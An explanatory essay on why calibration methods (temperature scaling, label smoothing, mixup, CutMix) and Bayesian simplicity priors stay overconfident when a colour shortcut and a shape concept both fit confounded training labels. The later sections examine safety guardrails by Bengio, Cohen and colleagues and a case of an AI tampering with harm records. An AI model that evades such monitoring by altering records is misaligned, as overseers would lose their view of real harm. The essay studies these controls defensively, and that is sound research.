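Distance-aware methods replace a network's last layer or add a detector, but developers more often reduce overconfidence in one of three simpler ways. Temperature scaling shrinks the logits of a finished network, label smoothing trains a network on softened labels, and mixup trains it on blends of images. All three can lower confidence on a red square, but they lower it about as much on a red circle.

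| Method | Red circle | Red square, if the network uses only colour | Red square, if colour is three times as strong as shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit gap of 10 on a red circle) | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.97% |
| Temperature of 5 | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Mixup | 97% | 97% | 94% |

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

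$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data, without changing the network's weights. The method works well on ordinary test images. In a replication, *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 4.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

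A network that uses only colour gives a red circle and a red square the same logits, so it is equally confident about both at every temperature. Guo and colleagues also tested more flexible corrections, such as matrix scaling, which applies a linear transformation to the logits, and several methods that sort predictions into bins. These also use only the network's outputs, so they can't distinguish between two inputs with the same outputs.

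Fitting the temperature can raise confidence. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that a single best temperature exists if the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. For the coloured shapes, the held-out loss is $\log(1+e^{-10/T})$. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the gap to 20, which reduces this loss and raises confidence on the red square to over 99.9999%.

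Mattei and Loureiro give two possible reasons for a perfect held-out score. The inputs may determine the labels, in which case the network was underconfident, or the held-out set may be too small to include a mistake. They suggest keeping $T$ at or above 1, which would stop the increase in confidence but leave the red square at its original 99.995%. Without this limit, temperature scaling would also undo label smoothing, because the best temperature is zero for a network that classifies every held-out image correctly with 95% confidence.

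Now suppose 2% of the held-out labels are wrong because of careless labelling. The best temperature is then about 2.6, which brings confidence on a red circle down to 98%. A colour-only network is also 98% confident on the red square. The temperature reflects how often people mislabelled ordinary images, and would be the same whether the labels meant colour or shape.

A developer could also set a high temperature by hand. In the two-weight network, a temperature of 5 widens the difference in confidence between the red circle and the red square from 0.03 to 5 percentage points. But a slightly pale red circle would still get about the same confidence as the red square. Mattei and Loureiro describe some extensions that use a second neural network to set a temperature for each input. Such a network could in principle set a high temperature for red squares, but the held-out data contain no red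 squares for it to learn from.

Temperature scaling also does little for inputs that differ from the held-out data in more ordinary ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted the temperature on clear satellite images, then tested the classifiers under simulated cloud. With temperature scaling, the average calibration error went from 40.0 to 40.3 points for models pretrained on satellite images, and from 24.1 to 25.1 for general-purpose models. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that methods that learn a separate temperature for each node of a graph fail in the same way when the data change.

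### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the labels during training. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$, the target probability for class $k$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 95% for the labelled class and 5% for the other. The loss on each image is lowest at a logit gap of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. Beyond that point the gradient pushes the gap back down, so the logits no longer grow without limit.

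This limits confidence but doesn't determine which concept the network learns. In the introduction's version of the two-weight network, where colour and shape are equally strong, every pair of weights that adds up to 2.9 gives the same minimal loss, whichever feature has the larger weight.

A variant called label relaxation also doesn't determine which concept the network learns. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, describes its loss as zero whenever the labelled class has at least a set probability, such as 90%. A colour-only network could therefore stop training at 90% confidence, and it would be 90% confident about red squares too.

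### Whether smoothing helps the second feature

Label smoothing sets the same finite target for every image, so it might encourage a network to learn a second feature. The logit penalty in spectral decoupling can do this when some red circles are paler than others.

But the same pressure can remove the second feature. Suppose colour always has a strength of 1, while shape varies between 2 and 6. Standard training moves towards the max-margin solution, which gives shape twice the weight of colour, so the network classifies a red square as B. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when every image has a gap of exactly 2.9, which requires a weight of 2.9 on colour and none on shape. The network then classifies the red square as A with 95% confidence.

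Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers with two classes. As one feature varies less and less within each class, the weight that label smoothing or mixup gives to the more variable features shrinks towards zero. Training with weight decay instead gives the more variable features at least half of the squared length of the weight vector, if they separate the classes by a larger margin.

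They tested the theory on completely confounded data. In training photographs of aeroplanes and cars, they set one colour value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and left the test photographs unchanged. They trained linear classifiers at 20 strengths of each method. Test error was high at every strength of label smoothing and mixup, because the classifiers relied on the altered pixel. Every nonzero amount of weight decay gave significantly lower error.

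A small neural network behaved similarly on handwritten digits with a different faint background colour for each class. When Chidambaram and Ge swapped the colours between classes in the test images, networks trained with label smoothing or mixup did badly, while those trained with weight decay did much better. This shows that label smoothing can lead a network to rely on the background colour when ordinary training would have learned the digit. Weight decay succeeded only when the colours were faint, so the experiment does not show that it generally prevents shortcuts.

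Puli and colleagues found that equal margins favour the reliable feature, which seems to conflict with this, but their finding depended on exceptions to the shortcut. Without exceptions, a model can easily make the margins equal by using a shortcut that looks the same in every image, whereas the object usually varies. Under complete confounding, label smoothing would help the intended concept if that concept were the more constant feature, but a background or a watermark is often more constant than the object.

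### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

The proportion $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 75% red circle and 25% blue square looks like two transparent pictures overlaid, and its target is 75% A.

If a red circle is (1, 1) and a blue square is (−1, −1), this blend is (0.5, 0.5). Every other blend of the two also has equal values for colour and shape, because mixing changes both in the same proportion. No blend is close to the red square at (1, −1). A network can match the blended labels equally well by judging how red the picture is or how circular it is.

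Blending keeps confidence below 100%. Suppose a network like the two-weight one uses only colour, $\lambda$ is equally likely to take any value, and the blended pairs are chosen at random. The average loss is then lowest when the gap on an unblended red circle is about 3.5, so the network is 97% confident on both the red circle and the red square.

Evidence on whether mixup improves calibration is mixed even without a shortcut. *On Mixup Training* (2019) proposed it as a way to improve calibration, but Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found that it does not necessarily help. Mixup can make networks underconfident. According to *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025), choosing the mixing strength means trading off accuracy against calibration.

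The errors can be large on corrupted images. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) measured a calibration error of 20.8 points for a mixup variant called NoisyMix on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. A modified training procedure reduced this to 7.8 points, while accuracy rose by only 0.25 points. The same paper found that stronger mixing can make calibration substantially worse.

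### CutMix

CutMix is a harder case because it can separate features that lie in different parts of an image. It pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels according to area. *CutMix* (2019) defines it as

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

where $M$ is 1 for pixels from the first image and 0 for pixels from the second, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the first image's share of the area.

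In the collages of digits and vehicles, CutMix might replace exactly the top half of a car collage, which shows a 0, with the top half of a truck collage, which shows a 1. The result is a 1 above a car, labeled 50% for each class. This is a decoupled input, and a network that learns to match the label will be appropriately unsure about it.

The 50% comes from the area of the patch, not from ambiguity in the original labels. Suppose the drain in a chest X-ray covers 2% of the picture. Pasting that 2% into a healthy patient's X-ray produces a label of only 2% for a collapsed lung, which discourages the network from relying on the drain. A background that covers 80% of a photograph would have the opposite effect, since pasting it into another photograph would produce a label of 80% for the background's usual class. When two features conflict, CutMix therefore tends to favour the larger one.

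CutMix can unintentionally add evidence for colour over shape, even though it cannot swap one without the other in a red circle, where both occupy the same pixels. If a rectangle cut from inside a large red circle covers a tenth of a picture of a blue square, the label becomes 10% A even though the picture contains no circle. The colour rule fits that label better than the shape rule does.

*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) gives theoretical support for the idea that CutMix makes networks use more of the image. It studies a small convolutional network whose inputs consist of separate patches. One patch contains a feature that indicates the class, and the rest contain noise. These features can be common, rare or extremely rare. Standard training learns only the common ones and memorises noise to classify the other training examples. Cutout, which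 blanks out random patches, also learns the rare ones, and CutMix learns all three kinds.

The theorems imply large differences in accuracy, because the network can only guess when it has not learned an image's feature. If the three kinds of feature occurred in 80%, 15% and 5% of images, test accuracy would be about 90% for standard training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix. CutMix does best because its loss is lowest when every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output. The noise patches then contribute too, and Oh and Yun note that this could harm performance on real images.

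That theorem covers only images with one feature each. If its result extended to images with two features in separate patches, the features would contribute equally and cancel out when they conflicted, leaving the network at 50%. But measurements on more realistic images show a much less balanced effect.

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) tested several training methods on UrbanCars, a set of artificial scenes in which a network must tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method loses when these cues point to the wrong class.

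| Training method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Mixup | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |

CutMix more than halved the drop from a wrong object but nearly tripled the drop from a wrong background. Labelling by area would explain both changes, since the background fills much more of the picture than the object. Mixup slightly reduced each drop, but with both cues wrong the drop was still 61.8 points.

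Results for a shortcut in ImageNet are less consistent. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and networks learn to associate it with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test photograph lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 26.7 points, compared with 18.6 for one trained with mixup and 14.8 for one trained with CutMix. When each method was used only to retrain the last layer, the drops were nearly the same, at 25.4 points for standard training, 24.9 for mixup and 25.8 for CutMix. CutMix may therefore need to influence the earlier layers to have much effect on a shortcut.

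As *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out, identifying a shortcut generally requires outside information, and random cutting and pasting adds none.

*SelecMix*, a version of mixup, uses an auxiliary model to find pairs of examples that contradict the shortcut, then trains the main network on blends of them. This works well even when such exceptions are rare. But part of the benefit comes from using the exceptions more often, and a training set of only red circles and blue squares has none.

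The effect of CutMix on calibration also depends on how accurate its mixed labels are. In *OA-CutMix* (2026), vision transformers trained with CutMix had an average calibration error of 8.75 points across several datasets, compared with 6.03 for mixup. Labels that better matched the content of each patch reduced the CutMix error to 3.27 points. Such labels would indicate how much of each object is visible, but not whether A means "red" or "circle".

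### Ranking mistakes by confidence

In many applications, the exact confidence matters less than whether mistakes have lower confidence than correct answers. If they do, a system can answer when confidence is high and pass the remaining cases to a person, which researchers call selective classification. A colour-only network cannot do this for red squares because it gives them the same confidence as red circles. Ranking one against the other by confidence gives an AUC of 0.5, and none of the three methods changes that.

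Label smoothing and mixup can also make confidence worse at separating correct answers from mistakes on ordinary images. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this separation on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*.

| Network | AUC with standard training | AUC with mixup | AUC with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.901 | 0.862 | 0.814 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.836 |
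| DenseNet | 0.931 | 0.899 | 0.828 |

The methods did improve calibration in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues explain that the improvement comes largely from lowering confidence on every example, which makes correct answers harder to distinguish from mistakes. On CIFAR-100 the losses were smaller. Temperature scaling had little effect, lowering the AUC of ResNet110 from 0.908 to 0.892 in a separate comparison. With two classes it cannot change the confidence ranking, because dividing every logit gap by the same number keeps the gaps in the same order.

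Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found a more specific cause in the training gradients. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing pushes the highest logit down with a force of

$$\varepsilon\left(\pi - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the true probability that the prediction is right. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the force is about 0.1 on a prediction that is certainly right and almost zero on one that is certainly wrong. Correct predictions therefore lose confidence while confident mistakes keep theirs.

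The test combined 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same kinds of object, which the networks had not trained on. Each network gave a label only for the 10% of images it was most confident about.

| Smoothing strength | Sketches among the answers | Error rate on those sketches | Error rate on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
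| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the network gave answers for more sketches, and its error rate on those answers was nearly three times as high. On photographs alone, the smoothed networks could answer almost nothing if their error rate had to stay at or below 1%. In a street scene, a standard network and a smoothed one both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed one was much more confident in that prediction.

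The imbalance arises when a network fits some training images better than others. A colour-only network fits every red circle and blue square equally well, so the imbalance does not explain its 95% confidence on the red square. The network is that confident because the red square's logits match a red circle's.

Xia and colleagues largely repaired the ranking by subtracting the average logit from each logit, dividing the results by their norm and using the largest as the confidence score. This works because, after label smoothing, mistakes have a higher top logit than correct answers with the same softmax confidence. With two classes, however, every input gets the same score, whatever the gap between its logits. Scores can differ when there are more classes, but a red circle and a red square with the same logits still get the same score.

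## Would exact Bayesian inference with a simplicity prior notice?

Standard training keeps only one network, so there is no second concept to compare it with on a red square. A Bayesian reasoner starts with many hypotheses, gives each a probability (the prior), and uses the data to update those probabilities (the posterior). It predicts a label by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, and this average is called the posterior predictive. The colour rule and the shape rule both fit the training labels, so both stay in the average. Because they predict different labels for a red square, the reasoner should be less confident about it.

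In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use this argument to recommend Bayesian methods for safety. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action is harmful. A learner trained in the usual way can rely entirely on the explanation that predicts no harm without increasing its training loss. A Bayesian average would include both explanations, so the predicted risk would not be zero.

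The same paper proposes a prior that favours short explanations, which can remove almost all of the doubt. No computer could do the calculation exactly for realistic hypotheses, but we can use the ideal case to tell whether silent overconfidence comes only from the shortcuts of standard training or also from the preference for simplicity.

### The posterior odds

Let $c$ be the colour rule, $s$ the shape rule and $D$ the training data. Bayes' rule gives

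$$\frac{P(c \mid D)}{P(s \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid c)}{P(D \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(c)}{P(s)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the ratio of the two rules' likelihoods, which measure how well each rule predicts the labels. Both rules predict every training label equally well, so this fraction is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Careless labelling does not change this, because each wrong label counts equally against both rules.

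Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in the 1960s. It gives a hypothesis a probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program). If someone wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, $2^{-K}$ would be the chance of producing one particular program of $K$ bits. If the shape rule takes $d$ more bits than the colour rule, the posterior odds in favour of colour are

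$$\frac{2^{-K}}{2^{-(K+d)}} = 2^d$$

If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability that a red square is an A is $2^d/(1+2^d)$.

| Extra bits for the shape rule | Odds in favour of colour | Confidence that a red square is A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | About a million to 1 | 99.9999% |

Confidence falls below 90% only if the two rules differ in length by less than about 3.2 bits. Three bits are just enough to pick one item from a list of eight, so the rules must be almost equally long. After standard training, the two-weight network with colour three times as strong as shape was 99.97% confident about a red square. An exact Bayesian reasoner would be as confident if the rules differed by about 11.5 bits.

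The example of two equally good explanations belongs in the first row of the table. Bengio and colleagues point out that when two theories have equal likelihood, the shorter one is exponentially more probable.

The reasoner would change its mind quickly if it received labels that distinguish the two rules. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and a red square arrives with the label B. The shape rule gave that label a probability of 99% and the colour rule gave it 1%, so the odds shift towards shape by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. Two such labels overturn a 10-bit gap, and four overturn a 20-bit gap.

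A theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, explains why the training data cannot do the same. When observations are independent draws from one source, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by an average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $\tau$ the rival. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two theories predict the data. If every theory in the collection makes different predictions and the true one has a prior above zero, the posterior converges on the truth. Under complete confounding, the colour and shape rules make identical predictions about the training source. Their divergence is zero, so the odds never move.

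### The choice of description language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The colour rule is short in a language with a built-in instruction for reading a pixel's colour, but the shape rule might be shorter in a language with an instruction for recognising outlines.

The length of the shortest program for a hypothesis differs between any two general-purpose languages by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann note that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the code for a chosen hypothesis is a single 0.

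With enough data, the constant usually becomes unimportant, because the evidence grows with the number of examples and the constant does not. But completely confounded data don't favour either rule, so which one is more probable depends on the language. Suppose the colour rule takes 8 bits in one language and 18 in another, while the shape rule takes 18 bits in the first and 8 in the second. A reasoner using the first language is 99.9% sure that the red square is an A, and one using the second is 99.9% sure that it is a B.

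A reasoner that divides its prior equally between the two languages gives each rule the same total weight, so its confidence in A is 50%. Mixing languages can restore the doubt, but only if someone includes a language in which the shape rule is short and gives that language enough weight. With 1% of the prior on that language, confidence in A would be about 99%. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language as an open question.

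In English, "red" and "round" are about equally long, but in the card-sorting experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, a ResNet20 needed about 1,200 parameters to learn colour and 17,600 to learn shape. Even if each extra parameter added only a hundredth of a bit to the description length, the gap would be 164 bits. Exact inference would leave doubt where a person would feel it if the prior measured simplicity in a language close to human vocabulary, but probably not if the language were based on pixels.

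The Bayesian account of neural networks by Mingard and colleagues avoids choosing a programming language by using a function's parameter share, $P(f)$, as its prior. The likelihood is 1 for a function that gets every training label right and 0 for any other. For every function that fits the training set $S$, the posterior is therefore

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior of all the functions that fit. Any difference between the posteriors of two fitting functions comes entirely from the prior, as it does for the colour and shape rules.

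For the two-weight network, this prior is milder than the one based on programs. When colour is three times as strong as shape, about 80% of the weight settings that fit the training data follow the colour rule. If each setting counts equally, the exact average gives A a probability of about 80% on a red square, equivalent to a gap of 2 bits. The probability rises to 94% when colour is ten times as strong and 99.4% when it is a hundred times as strong. An exact average over this network's weights would therefore reflect the conflict much better than the network that gradient descent produces, at least while the features have similar strengths.

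Mingard and colleagues also cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent finds each function with roughly its posterior probability, across several datasets and architectures. Even where this is true, one training run returns only one function. If 80% of the posterior favours colour, a developer who trains once will probably get a colour rule and see no sign of the other 20%.

### Many complicated rivals

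The calculation with two rules ignores all the others that fit the labels. Complicated rules each have a tiny prior, but there are very many of them. In the networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, these effects roughly cancel, so the total prior weight is almost the same at each level of complexity.

Training data eliminate most complicated functions. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability

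$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

A function with a 1% error rate has about a 0.004% chance of fitting all of 1,000 training examples. Mingard and colleagues combined this probability with the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. The predictions matched the main trends for three target functions and several sizes of training set.

No amount of training data can eliminate a function that is wrong only on inputs the training source never produces. If the source produces only red circles and blue squares, the rule "sort by colour, but reverse the answer for red squares" makes no errors on them, so the reasoner can't rule it out however many it sees.

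With only two colours and two shapes, four rules fit the labels: A could mean "red", "circular", "red and circular" or "red or circular". The last two rules need both features, so they are probably longer than either simple rule. They also disagree about the red square, so they roughly cancel out. If complicated rules hold a share $w$ of the posterior and split evenly on the red square, while the colour rule holds nearly all the rest, confidence that the red square is A is about $1 - w/2$, which falls below 90% when $w$ exceeds 20%.

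Complicated rules could reach such a share if there were enough of them. If every rival were 10 bits longer than the colour rule, 114 rivals that call the red square B would lower confidence to 90%. At 20 bits longer, it would take about 117,000. But a prior over all possible programs cannot give equal weight to infinitely many levels of complexity, because the total would exceed 1. The weight per level must eventually fall, and how much doubt remains depends on the details of the prior.

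Doubt from arbitrary exceptions would also be uninformative, because an exception can reverse the answer for a red circle in unusual light as easily as for a red square. Confidence would drop for any unfamiliar input, whether or not a second sensible concept fits the labels, much as it does with distance-aware methods.

### When high confidence is correct

A reasoner that is 99.9% sure about a red square may be reasoning correctly. Suppose that, in each of many tasks, someone draws a concept with probability $2^{-K}$ and uses it to label some data. Among the tasks where a colour rule and a shape rule both fit and the shape rule is 10 bits longer, colour would be the intended concept in 1,024 out of every 1,025. Confidence of 99.9% would therefore be calibrated, even on decoupled inputs, and a less confident reasoner would do worse.

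People do not choose concepts this way. They label X-rays for collapsed lungs because the diagnosis matters to patients, even though a chest drain may be easier to describe. They also tend to train classifiers for concepts they cannot express as a short rule, because simpler distinctions, such as whether a photograph is bright or dim, can be made without training one.

Suppose shape is the intended concept in 30% of the tasks with a 10-bit gap. The reasoner's average log loss on red squares is then about 2.1. Always answering 50% would give 0.69, and always answering 70% for colour would give 0.61. The training data cannot reveal this overconfidence, but a reasoner that received feedback from many earlier tasks could learn how often people mean shape and adjust its prior.

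No prior is right in every world. Mingard and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that all learners do equally badly on average across every possible target function. Their own experiments also show an error toward simplicity, which matters for concept ambiguity. When they trained a network with the normal simplicity bias on half of the 128 possible inputs, the function it found most often was typically simpler than the target.

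### What averaging hides

With a gap of 10 bits, the shape rule still has a weight of about 0.1% in the posterior. The averaged prediction gives only a 99.9% probability that the red square is an A. A reasoner with no rival hypothesis would give the same figure if it expected one label in a thousand to be a careless mistake. Someone who sees only the prediction cannot tell these situations apart, but could do so by finding the two rules in the posterior and comparing their answers.

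Averaging hides less disagreement when the output is a number instead of a class. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025), Fisher and Marzouk studied networks whose posterior predictive they could calculate exactly. They restricted the first-layer weights to a fixed list of settings, so the prediction was a weighted sum of bell curves, one for each setting. They constructed 1,000 settings meant to fit the training data equally well. Some predicted clearly different values for a new input, and the averaged distribution had several peaks.

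The peaks show that different explanations remain possible. With two classes, the prediction is a single probability, so it has no peaks. Fisher and Marzouk also restricted the prior to settings that fit well, so their result does not show that rival peaks would stay visible under a strong preference for simplicity.

The posterior can also distinguish concept ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Suppose the shape rule is 10 bits longer than the colour rule, and an exception for unusual light adds 25 bits. For each image and each possible answer, one could search for the shortest rule that fits the training labels and gives that answer.

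| Image | Shortest rule that gives A | Shortest rule that gives B | Extra bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle from the training set | Colour | None | – |
| Red square | Colour | Shape | 10 |
| Red circle in unusual light | Colour | Colour, reversed in unusual light | 25 |

The averaged prediction gives A a probability of at least 99.9% for all three images. A search for rivals within 15 bits of the best rule would flag only the red square. This would meet Arbital's requirement to notice several plausible concepts and let the user choose.

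A cutoff of 5 bits would miss the shape rule, and a cutoff of 30 bits would also flag the unusual light. If the shape rule were 40 bits longer than the colour rule, any cutoff that flagged the red square would also flag the oddly lit circle.

### Cautious rules over plausible hypotheses

Some proposals use the posterior directly by acting on the worst prediction of any plausible hypothesis. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that does this. The agent's hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. Starting with the most probable, it adds world-models to a set until their total posterior probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models.

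With $\beta = 95\%$ and a 10-bit gap, the agent would keep only the colour rule, which alone covers 99.9% of the posterior. A rival is guaranteed to be included only if $\beta$ exceeds 1 minus the rival's weight. Including the shape rule would therefore require $\beta$ above about 99.9%, or above 99.9999% if the gap were 20 bits.

Suppose $\beta$ is high enough and a wrong label means no reward ever again. Labelling the red square as A is worth nothing if the shape rule is true, and labelling it as B is worth nothing if the colour rule is true. Every action then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent defers to a mentor, who could be a human. It also defers at other times, with a probability that rises with how much more reward the mentor might obtain. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of deferring approaches zero over time and that the agent eventually does at least as well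 as the mentor.

Their main safety theorem relies on a completely confounded pair of hypotheses. Let $\mu$ be the true world and $E$ an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Let $\mu_E$ be a world identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. Nothing the agent observes before $E$ can distinguish these worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value, $c_E$. An agent that keeps $\mu_E$ among its plausible models will not cause $E$ itself. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time, except perhaps on the mentor's decision, is at least

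$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior of the true world. The denominator is simply the prior of $\mu_E$. If that is $2^{-20}$, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ within about $10^{-8}$ of 1. The designers do not need to describe $E$ to the agent, which is a considerable advantage, but the calculation is intractable in general.

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues applies a similar idea to guardrails, which block an action if its estimated risk is too high. They describe a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. In a vote, the majority can overrule the member who correctly predicts harm. Following whichever member predicts the most harm ensures that the committee does not underestimate the risk.

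Real theories are not equally plausible, so the paper gives a rule for deciding which ones count. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable theories. If

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*)$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest risk estimate in the set is never below the true risk. With a 10-bit gap, the shape rule stays in the set if $\alpha$ is at most 1/1,025. But if the true theory has a prior of $2^{-30}$, a 99% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-11}$, which admits a huge range of other theories too.

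They also give a simpler rule for independent data that uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. That rule can fail under complete confounding. Suppose the colour rule implies a 1% chance of harm and the shape rule implies certain harm. With a 10-bit gap, the products are about 0.01 and 0.001, so the guardrail would use the colour rule's estimate of 1%. The theorem behind this rule requires all theories to make different predictions about the data, so it does not cover this case.

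Bengio and colleagues discuss two completely confounded theories that matter for guardrails, one predicting when harm occurs and the other predicting when someone records harm. While the recording works, the theories agree on every observation, so their odds stay at the prior odds. If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory, because they consist of records. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories probably stay in the set until that failure. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

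The researchers tested the guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 theories. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the guardrail rarely blocked anything. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the averaged prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. All 1,024 lists had the same prior, so no simple theory started with an overwhelming advantage, and the game did not test whether a cautious rule catches an improbable rival theory that averaging hides.

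### Scientist AI

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues builds on these ideas to propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. A world model generates theories weighted by their posterior probability, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over them. The system could estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

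The paper describes a guardrail that can reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some of the sufficiently plausible interpretations of a safety instruction. It also describes estimating the expected probability of harm, which can give a different result. If the shape rule has a weight of 0.1% and implies certain harm, while the colour rule implies none, the expected probability of harm is 0.1%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% on that probability would allow the action. A guardrail that counted any interpretation with a weight above 0.01% as plausible would reject it.

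According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million to develop this approach. A more recent version appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. The proposed guardrail compares the log odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log odds if it withholds the answer. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

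This comparison can detect a rival with a small weight when withholding an answer is very safe. Suppose withholding carries a 0.001% risk. With a 10-bit gap, releasing the answer carries a risk of about 0.1%, which raises the log odds by about 4.6. With a 20-bit gap, the increase is only about 0.1, so the answer would pass most thresholds.

The 2026 paper guarantees safety only relative to the posterior, not the truth. It acknowledges that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior or too little data, and that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises every relevant hazard. A perfectly trained predictor would therefore reproduce the reasoner's 99.9% confidence about the red square. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

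The proposed system might help with ambiguous labels because it would store most human statements as records that someone made a claim, and treat whether the claim is true as a separate question. A label would then be evidence about what the labeller meant. Other evidence about how people name objects could change the odds between colour and shape, even if no training image does.

### When a question is worth its cost

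A reasoner does not need low confidence to have a good reason to ask. Suppose a question costs $C$, a mistake costs $L$ and a person can say for certain which label is right. For a single red square, asking pays when

$$\frac{L}{1+2^d} > C$$

With a 10-bit gap, asking a question is worthwhile only if a mistake would be more than 1,025 times as bad as asking. A doctor might consider missing a collapsed lung that much worse than asking. With a 20-bit gap, the mistake would have to be about a million times as bad.

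One answer also settles how to classify every later red square. If the reasoner expects to classify 1,000 of them, the wrong concept would produce 1,000 mistakes. With a 10-bit gap, the expected number of mistakes without asking is about 0.98, so asking is worthwhile if a question is less of a burden than 0.98 mistakes. A developer who looks at each prediction separately would see a 0.1% risk every time and might never ask, although all those risks depend on the same unanswered question.

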